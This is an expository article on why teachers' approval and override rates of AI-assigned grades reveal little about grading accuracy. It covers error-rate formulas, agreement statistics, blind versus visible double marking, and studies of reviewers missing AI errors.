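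One question in the evaluation asked students to "discuss" the consequences of a worsening trade and income deficit. The tutor gave an answer 4 out of 4 and called it a model response. The engine gave the same answer 1 because its settings required arguments on both sides, an interpretation of "discuss" that the designers describe as incorrect. Such a setting could lower the marks on many "discuss" questions, and students who assumed that the engine applied the official rules would have no reason to override those marks.

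CoGrader's high override rate is equally hard to interpret. Participants' final scores correlated strongly with the original course scores (0.90, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship), but those final scores included the participants' changes. Chen and colleagues do not report this correlation for the AI's unedited scores, so it is unclear whether the changes brought the grades closer to the original ones.

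Many of the changes may instead reflect differences between the participants. One report had originally earned a B−, and the 12 participants gave it grades ranging from A− to C. If the AI had proposed a B− every time, eight would still have given a different grade.

A disagreement can also reveal a mistake by the human grader. In AlGhamdi's study of handwritten university exams, a review of the differences between human and AI marks led to 19 decisions on individual questions. Seven overrode the AI's mark, mostly because the AI had given credit for keywords, and eight changed the human's mark to match the AI's.

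## What an approval rate implies about accuracy

The approval rate depends on how often the model is wrong, how often reviewers change its wrong scores, and how often they mistakenly change its correct ones. These three rates are enough to calculate the approval rate, but schools usually need to work out the model's accuracy from the approval rate, which is much harder.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 essays and gets 100 of them wrong, which is an error rate (e) of 10%. Teachers change 60 of the 100 wrong scores, so their detection rate (d) is 60%. They also change 18 of the 900 correct scores, a false rejection rate (f) of 2%. That leaves 882 correct scores and 40 wrong ones that the teachers approved, or 922 in total, and the approval rate (A) is 92.2%. In symbols:

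A = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)

The first term is the share of all scores that are correct and approved, and the second is the share that are wrong and approved. The override rate (r) is whatever remains:

r = 1 − A = ed + (1 − e)f

Students and schools have more reason to care about the residual error, which is the share of approved scores that are wrong:

residual error = e(1 − d) ÷ A

In this example, the residual error is 40 out of 922 approved scores, or 4.3%. It leaves out the 78 scores that the teachers changed, some of which may still be wrong.

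A low residual error can reflect accurate AI scores rather than good reviewers. Suppose one teacher reviews quiz scores, of which 2% are wrong, and catches 30% of the errors. A colleague reviews essay scores, of which 20% are wrong, and catches 80%. If neither changes a correct score, 1.4% of the approved quiz scores and 4.8% of the approved essay scores are wrong, although the essay teacher is much better at finding mistakes. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) derives a formula of the same form for AI answers that people release without review, and warns against comparing improvements in residual error across sets of answers with different error rates.

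### How good and bad grading produce the same rate

In the simplest case, reviewers never change a correct score, so f = 0. If a school's model is wrong 3% of the time and its teachers catch every error, they approve 97% of the scores, and every approved score is correct.

At another school, the model is wrong 30% of the time and the teachers catch only 10% of the errors. Out of 1,000 scores, 300 are wrong and the teachers change 30 of them, so they also approve 97%. But 270 of the 970 approved scores, about 28%, are wrong. Catching so few errors would be surprising if the teachers read every essay, but not if they accept most scores without opening the work.

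A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose a school starts with an error rate of 10% and a detection rate of 60%, and its approval rate then rises from 94% to 97%. The model may have become twice as accurate, or the teachers may have become half as good at catching its mistakes:

| | Error rate | Detection rate | Approval rate | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 60% | 94% | 4.3% |
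| The model makes half as many errors | 5% | 60% | 97% | 2.1% |
| Teachers catch half as many errors | 10% | 30% | 97% | 7.2% |

Both changes can happen together, because people have less reason to check a model that is usually right. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who weighs the time spent checking an AI's drafts against the cost of missing an error. As the AI improves, the worker checks less. In the basic version of the model, errors get through at the same rate as before, until the AI becomes so accurate that checking is no longer worth the time.

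A teacher who behaved like this might miss four errors in every hundred scores when the model's error rate was 10%, and still miss four when it fell to 5%. The approval rate would rise from 94% to 99%, but students would receive as many wrong scores as before. The exact balance depends on Lijo's assumptions about how quickly checking finds errors, but the more general result, that workers who expect fewer errors check no more and usually less, holds without them.

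Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. When the instructions gave the briefs' error rate as a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none. Someone looking only at the approvals would have thought the briefs were better, although they were not. The experiment shows only that the detection rate can fall sharply while the error rate stays the same, because it did not involve people or grading.

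*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, gives another reason to expect detection rates to fall when a model improves. Human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets, and better models make errors rarer. A school that measured its teachers' detection rate last year can't assume it still holds after a major model upgrade.

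### Estimating the error rate from overrides

If a school knows the detection and false rejection rates, it can rearrange the formula for the override rate to find the model's error rate:

e = (r − f) ÷ (d − f)

Epidemiologists use the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of an imperfect test. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which introduced the correction, shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, because the test misses some cases and gives some healthy people a positive result. In grading, the reviewer corresponds to the test, a wrong score to the disease, and an override to a positive result.

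The correction can more than halve an estimate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 94% of infections and given a positive result to 3% of uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4%. At that prevalence, most of the positive results would be false, because 3% of the uninfected participants is more people than 94% of the infected ones.

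Teachers who review a very accurate grading model's scores could introduce more errors than they fix. If 99% of the scores are correct and teachers wrongly change 3% of those, this will happen even if they correct every score the model got wrong.

Researchers now use the correction when one AI model judges another's answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of an AI judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. The share of answers it marks as correct is higher than the true accuracy when that accuracy is below 75%, and lower when it is above. Lee and colleagues have people label a sample of the answers, use the labels to estimate how often the judge is wrong about correct answers and about incorrect ones, and adjust the share to account for both errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly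 Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in the same form as the formula above, with the share of failed answers in place of the share of wrong scores.

Applying the formula roughly to grading in the FeedbackWriter trial shows that the same override rate can come from good or quite poor checking. Teaching assistants in the trial changed 11.3% of the AI's judgements, while an expert who rated a separate set of essays from the course disagreed with 15.4%. Suppose the expert was right and the AI was equally accurate on both sets. If the assistants never changed a correct judgement, they caught about 73% of the errors. If they wrongly changed 5% of the correct judgements, they caught about 46%, and if they wrongly changed 10%, they caught about 18%.

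### When the correction breaks down

The correction divides by d − f, so it fails completely when the detection rate d equals the false rejection rate f. Reviewers who change 3% of wrong scores and 3% of correct scores will have an override rate of 3% however accurate the model is.

When d and f are close but not equal, the formula gives a very unstable estimate. If d is 60% and f is 2%, raising the override rate by one percentage point raises the estimated error rate by 1.7 points. If d is 10% and f is 5%, the same change raises the estimate by 20 points. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) recommends reporting the equivalent of d − f alongside any corrected estimate, and treating all estimates with more caution when that difference is small.

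A low override rate also makes the false rejection rate, the share of correct scores that teachers change, matter more. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) re-examines an antibody study in Santa Clara County, California. If the test gave false positives to 0.5% of uninfected people, as its developers' data suggested, between 0.4% and 1.8% of the population had been infected. But with a high enough false positive rate, the results were compatible with nobody having been infected. Similarly, an override rate of 3% could come entirely from teachers changing correct scores.

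The correction can also give a wrong error rate when the detection rate was measured on a different kind of error. Suppose a mathematics department finds that its teachers catch 90% of the AI's arithmetic mistakes. In the history department, teachers override 4.5% of the AI's essay scores. The history department uses the 90% figure and calculates an error rate of 5%. If its teachers catch only 30% of the errors in essay scores, the true error rate is 15%.

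Fiedler found a serious failure of this kind with AI judges. On a set of biology questions, two judges were each much better at telling right answers from wrong ones in one model's answers than in another's. Applying the same correction to both models ranked the wrong one higher with high confidence. In one simulation, a large enough difference in judge accuracy between the models made the corrected comparison worse than the uncorrected one.

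False rejection rates also vary with difficulty. *From Alarms to Probabilities* treats the people who review automated industrial vibration alarms as the imperfect test. It assumes that reviewers wrongly confirmed 5–10% of false alarms in groups of mostly easy cases and 15–30% in a group with many hard cases. In a blind test of only hard cases, the rate was 58%. The study therefore corrects each group separately, using a range for f instead of one number. A school could do the same for multiple-choice questions, short answers and essays.

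The formula sometimes gives an impossible error rate, an obvious sign that the assumed rates are wrong. If teachers override 30% of scores and the school believes that d is 20% and f is zero, the formula gives an error rate of 150%. Edwards and colleagues recommend discarding combinations of rates that could not have produced the observed result, but many of the remaining combinations are also wrong.

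### Limits without a detection rate

Most schools have never measured their teachers' detection rate, but they can still use the override rate as a lower bound on the error rate if they assume that teachers never change a correct score. Under that assumption, every override corrects a real error, so if teachers change 3% of the scores, at least 3% were wrong.

The override rate puts no useful upper limit on the error rate. If teachers never override a correct grade (f = 0), the error rate is r ÷ d, so an override rate of 3% implies an error rate of 6% if teachers catch half the errors, 30% if they catch a tenth, and 100% if they catch only 3%. An error rate of 100% is implausible for a working grading system, but ruling it out requires evidence other than the override rate.

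Even the lower limit depends on the assumption that teachers never change a correct score (f = 0). If they may wrongly change up to 2% of correct scores, an override rate of 3% shows only that the error rate is at least about 1%. If nobody knows how often they change correct scores, the override rate can't establish a lower limit above zero.

Chang and Zhang (2026) prove a similar result in *Multi-Agent Screening* for systems in which AI agents choose which items a human expert sees. In their example, AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 research papers to experts, who accept 120. The agents may have found all the acceptable papers or only 13% of them, because the experts never judged the other 800. Approved scores have the same problem when a teacher's approval doesn't reliably show that the score is right. A similar solution is to have someone carefully mark a random sample of the approved work.

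A school that can't do this yet can still report a range. If it has good reason to believe its teachers catch between 40% and 80% of errors and never change correct scores, an override rate of 3% implies an error rate between 3.75% and 7.5%. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) used this approach early in the pandemic. It combined test data from Illinois, New York and Italy with assumptions about test accuracy and untested people, and found that infections might be much more common than reported. The range is only as credible as the assumptions, but readers can see and dispute them.

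### Why more approvals do not settle the question

A vendor with millions of approved scores can measure the approval rate precisely, but it can't determine the model's accuracy from those approvals alone because it doesn't know how many errors the reviewers missed.

*LLM-as-Judge in Education* reports 92 overrides among 3,166 answers on the study platform Studitory. If these answers were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the override rate would be about 2.3% to 3.5%. But assuming users never overrode a correct grade, the error rate would be about 6% if they caught half the errors, 29% if they caught a tenth and 58% if they caught a twentieth. With ten times as many answers and the same override rate, the confidence interval would shrink to about 2.7% to 3.1%, but the three error estimates would hardly change. The platform has fields where users can rate the feedback and enter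 the score they think an answer deserves, which might have helped, but nobody had filled them in.

Lee and colleagues show this formally for AI judges. If the number of answers that the judge marks grows without limit, the remaining uncertainty depends only on the sample that people labelled. In one of their examples, it takes about 200 labelled answers to get a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. The HIV estimate has the same weakness. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the 2.4% estimate. Most of that error comes from the validation study, which included only 32 uninfected people, so giving the rapid test to thousands more women would not have fixed it.

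Even if teachers override none of the scores they review, the true override rate may be above zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) describes a simple rule for surgeons that applies here. If something has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3 ÷ n. If teachers approve 300 scores in a row, the true override rate is therefore probably no higher than 1%.

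However, the rule gives an upper limit for the rate of *overrides*, and a school needs one for the rate of errors. With f = 0, the school can get it by dividing the override limit by the detection rate. After 300 approvals in a row, the upper limit for the error rate is 1% if the teachers catch every error, 2% if they catch half and 10% if they catch a tenth, but no number of approvals sets a limit if they catch none.

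Vets face this problem when they try to show that a herd or a country is free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in a review of the available methods, describe a standard calculation that first supposes the disease is present at some chosen level and then finds the chance that testing would detect it. The equivalent for grading, again with f = 0 and assuming that reviews are independent, is:

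chance of at least one override in n reviews = 1 − (1 − ed)ⁿ

Suppose a model gets 10% of its scores wrong and teachers review 100 scores. If the teachers catch 60% of errors, the chance that they approve all 100 scores is only 0.2%, so approval of all 100 would be strong evidence against an error rate that high. If they catch 10% of errors, the chance is 37%, and approval of all 100 would be very weak evidence.

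Lijo applies the same rule to the decision to stop checking an AI's work. The AI has to produce 352 drafts in a row that pass an audit to show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.85% of its drafts contain an error. Lijo means an audit that would find the errors, so 352 quick approvals would not be enough.

### Error size and tolerance

All these formulas divide scores into right and wrong, so an error of one mark counts as much as an error of six. A three-mark and a one-mark disagreement in Studitory's evaluation would therefore count equally. In the first, the marking engine gave the "discuss" answer 1 out of 4 and the tutor gave it 4. In the second, on a four-mark question about transnational corporations, the tutor called a badly misspelled answer incomprehensible and gave it 0, while the engine recovered some of the meaning and gave it 1.

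If the tutor's marks are the standard and the tolerance is zero, each of these counts as one error. But the "discuss" error took three-quarters of the marks away from a student, while the other gave a student one mark that they arguably deserved. The paper criticises the tutor for judging the grammar instead of the content. By that standard, the engine's 1 may be right, in which case a teacher who changed it to the tutor's 0 would be making a false rejection.

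Small errors can also add up if they mostly go in the same direction. In AlGhamdi's study of handwritten exams, the AI graded papers an average of 0.68 marks out of 20 higher than the human grader did. A school that tolerates differences of up to one mark could record few errors in a system with this bias, even if the extra fraction of a mark changed some students' results from a fail to a pass.

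Changing the tolerance can affect the error rate more than changing the model would. AlGhamdi cites a study by Flodén in which ChatGPT 3.5 graded 463 answers from master's students three times each. About 70% of its scores were within 10% of the teacher's, but only 31% were within 5%. Its error rate was therefore about 30% if a school accepts differences of up to 10%, and 69% if it accepts only up to 5%.

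The tolerance also affects the reviewers' figures. A teacher who raises the street essay from 5 to the reference mark of 6 has caught an error if the tolerance is zero, but has made a false rejection if it is one mark. A school therefore has to use the same tolerance for e, d and f. If it tests teachers with scores that are four marks out and they catch 90%, it can't use that rate to estimate how many two-mark errors remain, because teachers may notice far fewer of those.

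## Approving a visible score compared with marking blind

A teacher who approves an AI's score and a teacher who gives the same score without seeing it both agree with that score, but the blind mark is stronger evidence that the score is right.

Suppose a teacher who has only the street essay and the rubric gives the essay a 5, and the AI also gives it a 5. Most likely, something in the essay led both of them to that score. If the teacher could see the AI's 5, the scores might have matched because the AI's score influenced the teacher.

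A small calculation shows how much difference this can make. Let a be the share of essays to which a teacher marking blind would give exactly the AI's mark, and c the share for which a teacher who can see the AI's mark simply adopts it. If the teacher marks the remaining essays as if blind, then:

exact agreement with the AI's mark visible = c + (1 − c)a

Suppose a teacher marking blind would give the same mark as the AI on 40% of essays (a), and would accept the AI's visible mark on 50% of the rest (c). With the mark visible, the teacher and the AI then agree on 70% of essays. If a is only 10% and c is still 50%, they agree on 55%. Blind agreement has fallen by 30 percentage points, but agreement with the mark visible has fallen by only 15.

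Blind marking rules out copying as an explanation for agreement, but it doesn't rule out a shared mistake.

### How to measure agreement

Suppose a teacher marks ten short answers blind on a scale from 0 to 4 and gives them 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. A model gives the same answers, in the same order, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 3, 3 and 4. A second program gives every answer a 2 without reading it.

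| Measure | Model | 2 for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 70% | 40% |
| Agreement within one mark | 90% | 80% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.4 marks | 0.8 marks |
| Mean signed error | +0.4 marks | 0 marks |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.75 | 0 |

Exact agreement is the share of answers that get identical marks. Agreement within one mark also counts answers whose marks differ by one. The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference, regardless of direction. The mean signed error is the average of the AI's mark minus the teacher's, so a positive figure means the AI gives higher marks on average. The program that gives everyone a 2 has a mean signed error of zero because the extra marks it gives weak answers cancel out the marks it takes from strong ones.

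Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for chance:

kappa = (Pa − Pc) ÷ (1 − Pc)

Pa is the exact agreement, and Pc is the exact agreement expected after shuffling each marker's marks at random among the answers. For the model, Pa is 0.70 and Pc is 0.26, so kappa is 0.44 ÷ 0.74, or 0.59. For the program that gives everyone a 2, agreement stays at 40% after shuffling, so it is no better than chance and kappa is zero.

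Quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, gives large differences their extra weight by squaring them:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference ÷ average squared difference after shuffling)

The model's average squared difference is 0.6, and shuffling would raise it to 2.4, so its QWK is 0.75. The testing organisation ACT says in *CRASE Essay Scoring Model Performance* (2023) that QWK is often within 0.01 of an ordinary correlation. But the two can differ more when a model is consistently harsh or generous. A model that gave every answer two marks more than the teacher did would still correlate perfectly with the teacher, but its QWK would be lower.

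It therefore helps to report more than one measure. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) compared AI and human marks on about 28 students' discrete mathematics exams. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to be more liberal with partial credit, its mean absolute error on the exam total fell from 12.66 marks to 8.00, but its correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34. The new marks were closer to the human marks on average, but the resulting ranking of students was less like the human graders' ranking.

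### Agreement within one mark on short scales

On a scale from 0 to 2, a program that gives everyone a 1 is always within one mark of the correct mark. If a person and a program each pick 0, 1 or 2 at random, they will be within one mark of each other 78% of the time (seven of the nine possible pairs). On a scale from 0 to 5, random marks will be that close 44% of the time (16 of 36 pairs).

This matters for a result that CoGrader, a commercial grading company, announced in November. The company compared its tool's scores with the official ones on 1,764 written answers from STAAR, the Texas state exams. *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026), a press release in EdTech Chronicle, reports that the two scores were within one point of each other on 98.3% of the answers.

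The 98.3% combines a rate of 99.7% for short answers with 96.0% for essays, which implies that about 60% of the responses were short answers. CoGrader's *AI STAAR SCR Grader* gives the scale for short answers in reading and English as 0 to 2. Giving every one of those answers a 1 would therefore produce 100% agreement within one point, slightly above the product's 99.7%.

The essay result is better evidence because essays are scored from 0 to 5, with up to three points for ideas and up to two for conventions such as spelling and grammar, according to CoGrader's *AI STAAR ECR Grader*. But giving every essay a 3 would still do fairly well if most essays scored between 2 and 4.

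Exact agreement is harder to achieve when marking blind, and CoGrader's figure for it is more impressive. The company reports that its tool matched the official score exactly on 80.4% of responses, and it puts exact agreement between two trained human raters at 63% to 75%. The gap between exact agreement and agreement within one point can be much wider. In a 2024 study that The Hechinger Report covered, ChatGPT came within one point of a human on 89% of one batch of essays but matched the human score exactly only about 40% of the time.

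The official scores came before the AI's, so no human rater could have copied the tool. However, the human scores may have influenced the tool's. CoGrader took the test responses from the state's published scoring guides and rater-training materials, and the tool also uses the published scoring guides to calibrate its marking. If some of the same responses were used for both calibration and testing, the tool already had the official scores for part of the test. Training materials also tend to contain clear examples of each score, which are probably easier to mark than ordinary classroom work.

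A more convincing test would use new responses from ordinary students, with two people marking each one blind. The company could then report exact agreement and QWK separately for short answers and essays. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* lists both measures among its evaluation metrics.

### Blind comparisons from 2026

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of AI and human marks. It used 761 psychology assignments that staff at three UK universities had already marked for students' degrees. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them without seeing the human marks or any marked examples. The researchers used a fifth of the assignments to choose the best of 27 prompts for each model, and tested the models on the other 608.

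Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had models mark a computer vision exam and a machine learning exam. Two people had independently marked every student's work, so the AI's errors can be compared with the disagreement between people on the same exam. The third comparison is AlGhamdi's. Claude Code, an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.6, graded 60 handwritten computer graphics exams, and AlGhamdi, who taught the course, marked 20 of them blind.

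| Study | Work compared | AI compared with human marks | Human markers compared with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi and colleagues | 608 psychology assignments | Best QWK 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham, 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan | Not measured; correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 in older studies |
| Habibullah and colleagues, computer vision | 570 exams out of 35 | Mean absolute error 1.64 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 2.61 |
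| Habibullah and colleagues, machine learning | 1,038 exams out of about 65 | Mean absolute error 3.40 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 5.13 |
| AlGhamdi | 20 handwritten exams out of 20 | Mean absolute error 0.85, correlation 0.97 | Not measured |

The psychology results are mediocre. All three models pulled marks towards the middle, giving the weakest assignments marks that were too high and the strongest marks that were too low. Averaging their marks didn't help because all three made the same error. The models also gave more credit for linguistic features of the writing than the human markers did. GPT-5.4 did best at Cambridge but was the weakest of the three on QWK and rank order at Manchester Metropolitan.

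Each of these assignments had only one final mark, so the level of agreement between human markers is uncertain. Corsi and colleagues therefore use a range from older research on UK psychology degrees, in which correlations between first and second markers ran from 0.47 to 0.93. The study they specifically describe as blind found a narrower range, 0.47 to 0.72. The best model's rank correlation at Cambridge was 0.67, which is within both ranges. At the other two universities, the models were near or below the bottom of both ranges.

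The computer science results look much better, with AI errors well below the disagreement between human graders, though Habibullah and colleagues point out that this comparison favours the AI. They compared each model with the average of two graders, which cancels some of the graders' individual errors, but compared the graders only with each other, so both graders' errors counted in full.

To estimate this advantage, suppose the errors of the AI and the two graders are independent and all have variance σ². The difference between the two graders' marks then has variance 2σ², while the difference between the AI's mark and the graders' average has variance 1.5σ². The AI's typical error would therefore be about 13% smaller than the typical difference between the graders, or roughly 2.26 marks instead of 2.61, even though the AI is no better than either grader.

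Gemini 3 Flash's 1.64 is also well below that. In a stricter test that treated each model as a third marker, Gemini 3 Flash did better than a human marker by about half a mark, GPT-5.5 was about level with the human markers, and Claude Opus 5 was about one mark worse on the same exam. The best models can mark this kind of work as well as the people who normally do it.

### Why the results differ

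Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of work being graded. For the computer science exams, the prompt contained a reference solution, grading guidelines and a breakdown of the points for each part of the task. A psychology essay has no reference solution. Detailed instructions also seem to have helped less with the essays, since the best prompts for all three models left out the university's full rubric.

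Claude Opus 4.6 marked both the psychology assignments and AlGhamdi's exams, so a better model can't explain the gap between their results. The handwritten exam mixed multiple-choice questions and short answers with harder ones, and marking was least reliable on the drawings. AlGhamdi's correlation of 0.97 comes from only 20 papers and one human marker, so it is weak evidence of how closely the system's marks would match another instructor's.

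Correlation and QWK tend to be higher when students' marks are more spread out, because it is easier to rank work that differs a lot in quality. But spread doesn't explain the differences between the three universities, since Manchester Metropolitan had the widest spread of marks and the lowest QWK.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Habibullah and colleagues added a short instruction to grade harshly, including the sentence "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." On the computer vision exam, this pushed 14 of 17 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) far outside the normal range of error. Three of the models gave almost everyone zero. On the machine learning exam, the same instruction made seven of the 17 more accurate, mostly because they had been too generous without it.

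Across those 17 models, errors on the two exams were also essentially uncorrelated, and the weakest model on one exam tied for best on the other. A university that wants to know how well a model marks its history essays therefore needs to have examiners mark some of them blind, then compare their marks with those the model gives using the prompt the university plans to use.

### What changes when the first mark is visible

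Exam boards studied the effect of seeing another person's mark long before language models existed. In double marking, two examiners mark the same script, and the board must decide whether the second can see the first's mark. In *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, Murphy (1979) had two senior examiners re-mark 200 scripts, half of which still carried the original marks and comments. Removing these made a "considerable difference" to how closely the marks agreed.

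*Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (Vidal Rodeiro, 2007) gives detailed figures for two GCSE exams, which students in England usually take at 16. For each subject, two senior or experienced examiners re-marked 200 scripts with the original marks and comments visible and 200 without them, splitting each set equally. The Classical Greek paper was out of 60 and the English paper out of 40.

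| Subject | First mark | Exact agreement with it | Average difference | More than 10% of the marks apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Greek | Hidden | 17% | 1.97 marks | 2.5% |
| Classical Greek | Visible | 50% | 0.67 marks | 0% |
| English | Hidden | 3% | 5.64 marks | 51.5% |
| English | Visible | 36% | 1.84 marks | 11.5% |

The formula at the start of this section gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. The figures are what we would expect if examiners adopted the visible mark on about 40% of the Greek scripts and a third of the English ones, and marked the rest as if blind. Examiners may instead have moved only part of the way towards the visible mark on many scripts.

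In English, the senior examiners gave an average of 25.3 when they marked blind, about three marks more than the original 22.1. When they could see the first marks, the same examiners gave an average of 22.7. This suggests that they had a more generous standard than the original markers and mostly gave it up when they saw the original marks.

Seeing earlier marks may influence examiners even when they read the scripts carefully. Examiners in this study marked five or six scripts an hour whether or not they could see those marks, so they don't seem to have saved time by skipping the reading. A teacher who reads every essay before approving the AI's score could be influenced in the same way.

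Vidal Rodeiro also considers a kinder interpretation: the first examiner's comments may point out something the second would have missed, and the second may then agree for good reasons. The correlations give this some support. In English, the original marks correlated at 0.70 with those of two assistant examiners who marked blind. The marks that senior examiners gave after seeing the originals correlated at 0.74 with the same blind marks. The second marking therefore seems to have improved the marks a little, but by much less than the high agreement would suggest.

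A larger study found that a second marking helps less when the second examiner can see the first one's marks. Fearnley (2005), in *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE*, had about 30 examiners in each of two subjects mark the same 100 scripts, and compared their marks with those of a senior examiner who had marked blind. When examiners worked independently, the average of two examiners' marks was 0.6 to 0.8 marks closer to the senior examiner's than a single examiner's mark was. When the second examiner could see the first one's marks, the average was 0.4 marks closer in English and no closer in Business Studies.

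### Checking coded answers in surveys

Statistical agencies have the same problem when they turn written survey answers into categories. One person, the coder, might read a description of someone's job and assign it an industry number, which another, the verifier, then checks. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, describes two ways to check codes. In dependent verification, the verifier sees the first code and decides whether to change it. In independent verification, other people code the answer without seeing the first code, and a rule such as a majority vote settles any disagreement.

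Approving an AI's grade is a form of dependent verification, in which the checker can see the first decision. At Statistics Sweden, the rule of thumb was that verifiers who could see the first code left half of the wrong codes unchanged, a detection rate of about 50%.

The agency measured this for Sweden's 1965 census by having three skilled coders independently code samples of the same material. In one sample, checking reduced errors on an easy item, a person's relationship to the head of the household, from 19 to 9 (53%). Errors were much more common for industry, which needed a three-digit code, and checking reduced them from 80 to 53 (only 34%). Lyberg cautions that these figures may make the verifiers look worse than they were, because some of the "errors" were codes that one of the three skilled coders had also chosen.

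Later work gave similar results. In *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012), coders who could see the first code missed at least half of the errors. In a related task, people checking a list of homes added only 81% of the homes missing from it.

Lyberg concludes that the best people should do the first round of coding instead of the checking, a recommendation that managers apparently disliked. If any verifier catches half the errors, checking reduces a coder's error rate from 20% to 10%, or from 10% to 5%. For grading, this suggests that a more accurate model may help more than a more expert reviewer, provided that reviewers don't check less as the model improves.

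Studies of survey coding and exam marking are only indirect evidence about AI grading, because a person made the first judgement in them, and teachers may trust a machine more or less than a colleague. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of dependent verification to people reviewing AI suggestions, and randomised experiments have since tested such reviewers directly.

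### When human markers disagree

Someone defending approval rates could reasonably reply that blind marks are only opinions too. The English examiners in Fearnley's study all marked the same 100 scripts, but their average marks ranged from 32.4 to 40.6 out of 54. A difference between an AI and one of those examiners would hardly prove the AI wrong.

Human disagreement is a bigger problem for approvals than for blind marks, because an approved mark may contain the AI's error as well as one person's. With blind marks, a school can at least measure how much people disagree and reduce the effect by averaging.

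If markers' errors are independent and equally large, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of markers. If each marker is typically four marks out, the average of four markers would typically be two marks out, and the average of 16 would be one mark out. Adding teachers who approve the same AI score doesn't reduce the error in this way, because they all start from a score that may be wrong. Beck and colleagues similarly point out that when data labellers see the same AI suggestion, their agreement may overstate the quality of their work.

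Panels can produce a stable ranking. In Fearnley's study, the average marks of two panels of English examiners had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for two senior examiners, although half the examiners on one panel had seen a partner's marks. The level of the marks was less stable. In Business Studies, the panels' averages were 28.2 and 25.6 out of 55, while the senior examiner who marked blind averaged 22.8. Fearnley found no consensus on the "true" score, so an exam board still has to decide whose standard to use.

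A panel also helps separate real errors from reasonable differences of opinion. If five teachers mark the street essay blind and give it 6, 6, 7, 6 and 7, an AI score of 3 is almost certainly wrong by their standard. If they give it 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9, there is little basis for calling the AI's 5 an error, and the rubric probably needs work. Over many essays, a panel can also show whether a model consistently scores too high or pulls marks towards the middle.

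A panel cannot correct a mistake that most of its members share. Lyberg gives an example from coding causes of death, where one instruction says to use code 111 for a certain diagnosis and a later one says to change it to 123 if a second diagnosis is also present. Two coders who stop reading after the first instruction will outvote the one who read both, who is then blamed for an error. In one series of tests, an expert judged that the majority had chosen the wrong code in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. Similarly, if essay markers all follow a rubric that rewards the wrong things, adding more markers won't correct the mistake.

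Independent marking is also expensive. Lyberg describes a cheaper version in which two people code each answer and a third codes it only if they disagree. A school could do the same with a random sample of essays and get a reasonable estimate of the model's error rate. The school would still not know how many of those errors its teachers catch when they review AI scores, because the independent markers never see those scores.

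## Why reviewers approve wrong scores

Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers catch by giving them AI output that contains known errors. In studies with teachers, tutors and online workers, reviewers left many of the errors uncorrected and also changed a good deal of output that was correct.

### A wrong mark next to the right answer

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in their own subject, already marked 5 out of 10, with a checklist showing which of its five answers were correct. For about half the teachers, four answers were correct, so the work deserved 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the work deserved 2 and the 5 was too generous. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the 5 came from a colleague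 and told the rest that it came from an AI grading system. They then asked every teacher what grade the exercise deserved.

The measure was the gap between each teacher's grade and the grade the work deserved, so a teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off in either case.

| The 5 was | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
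|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (work deserved 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too generous (work deserved 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 22%, according to the published result. That percentage is the estimated effect of 0.30 points, adjusted for differences between the teachers, divided by the 1.38-point gap under the colleague label. The unadjusted averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%. The label made no significant difference for generous marks.

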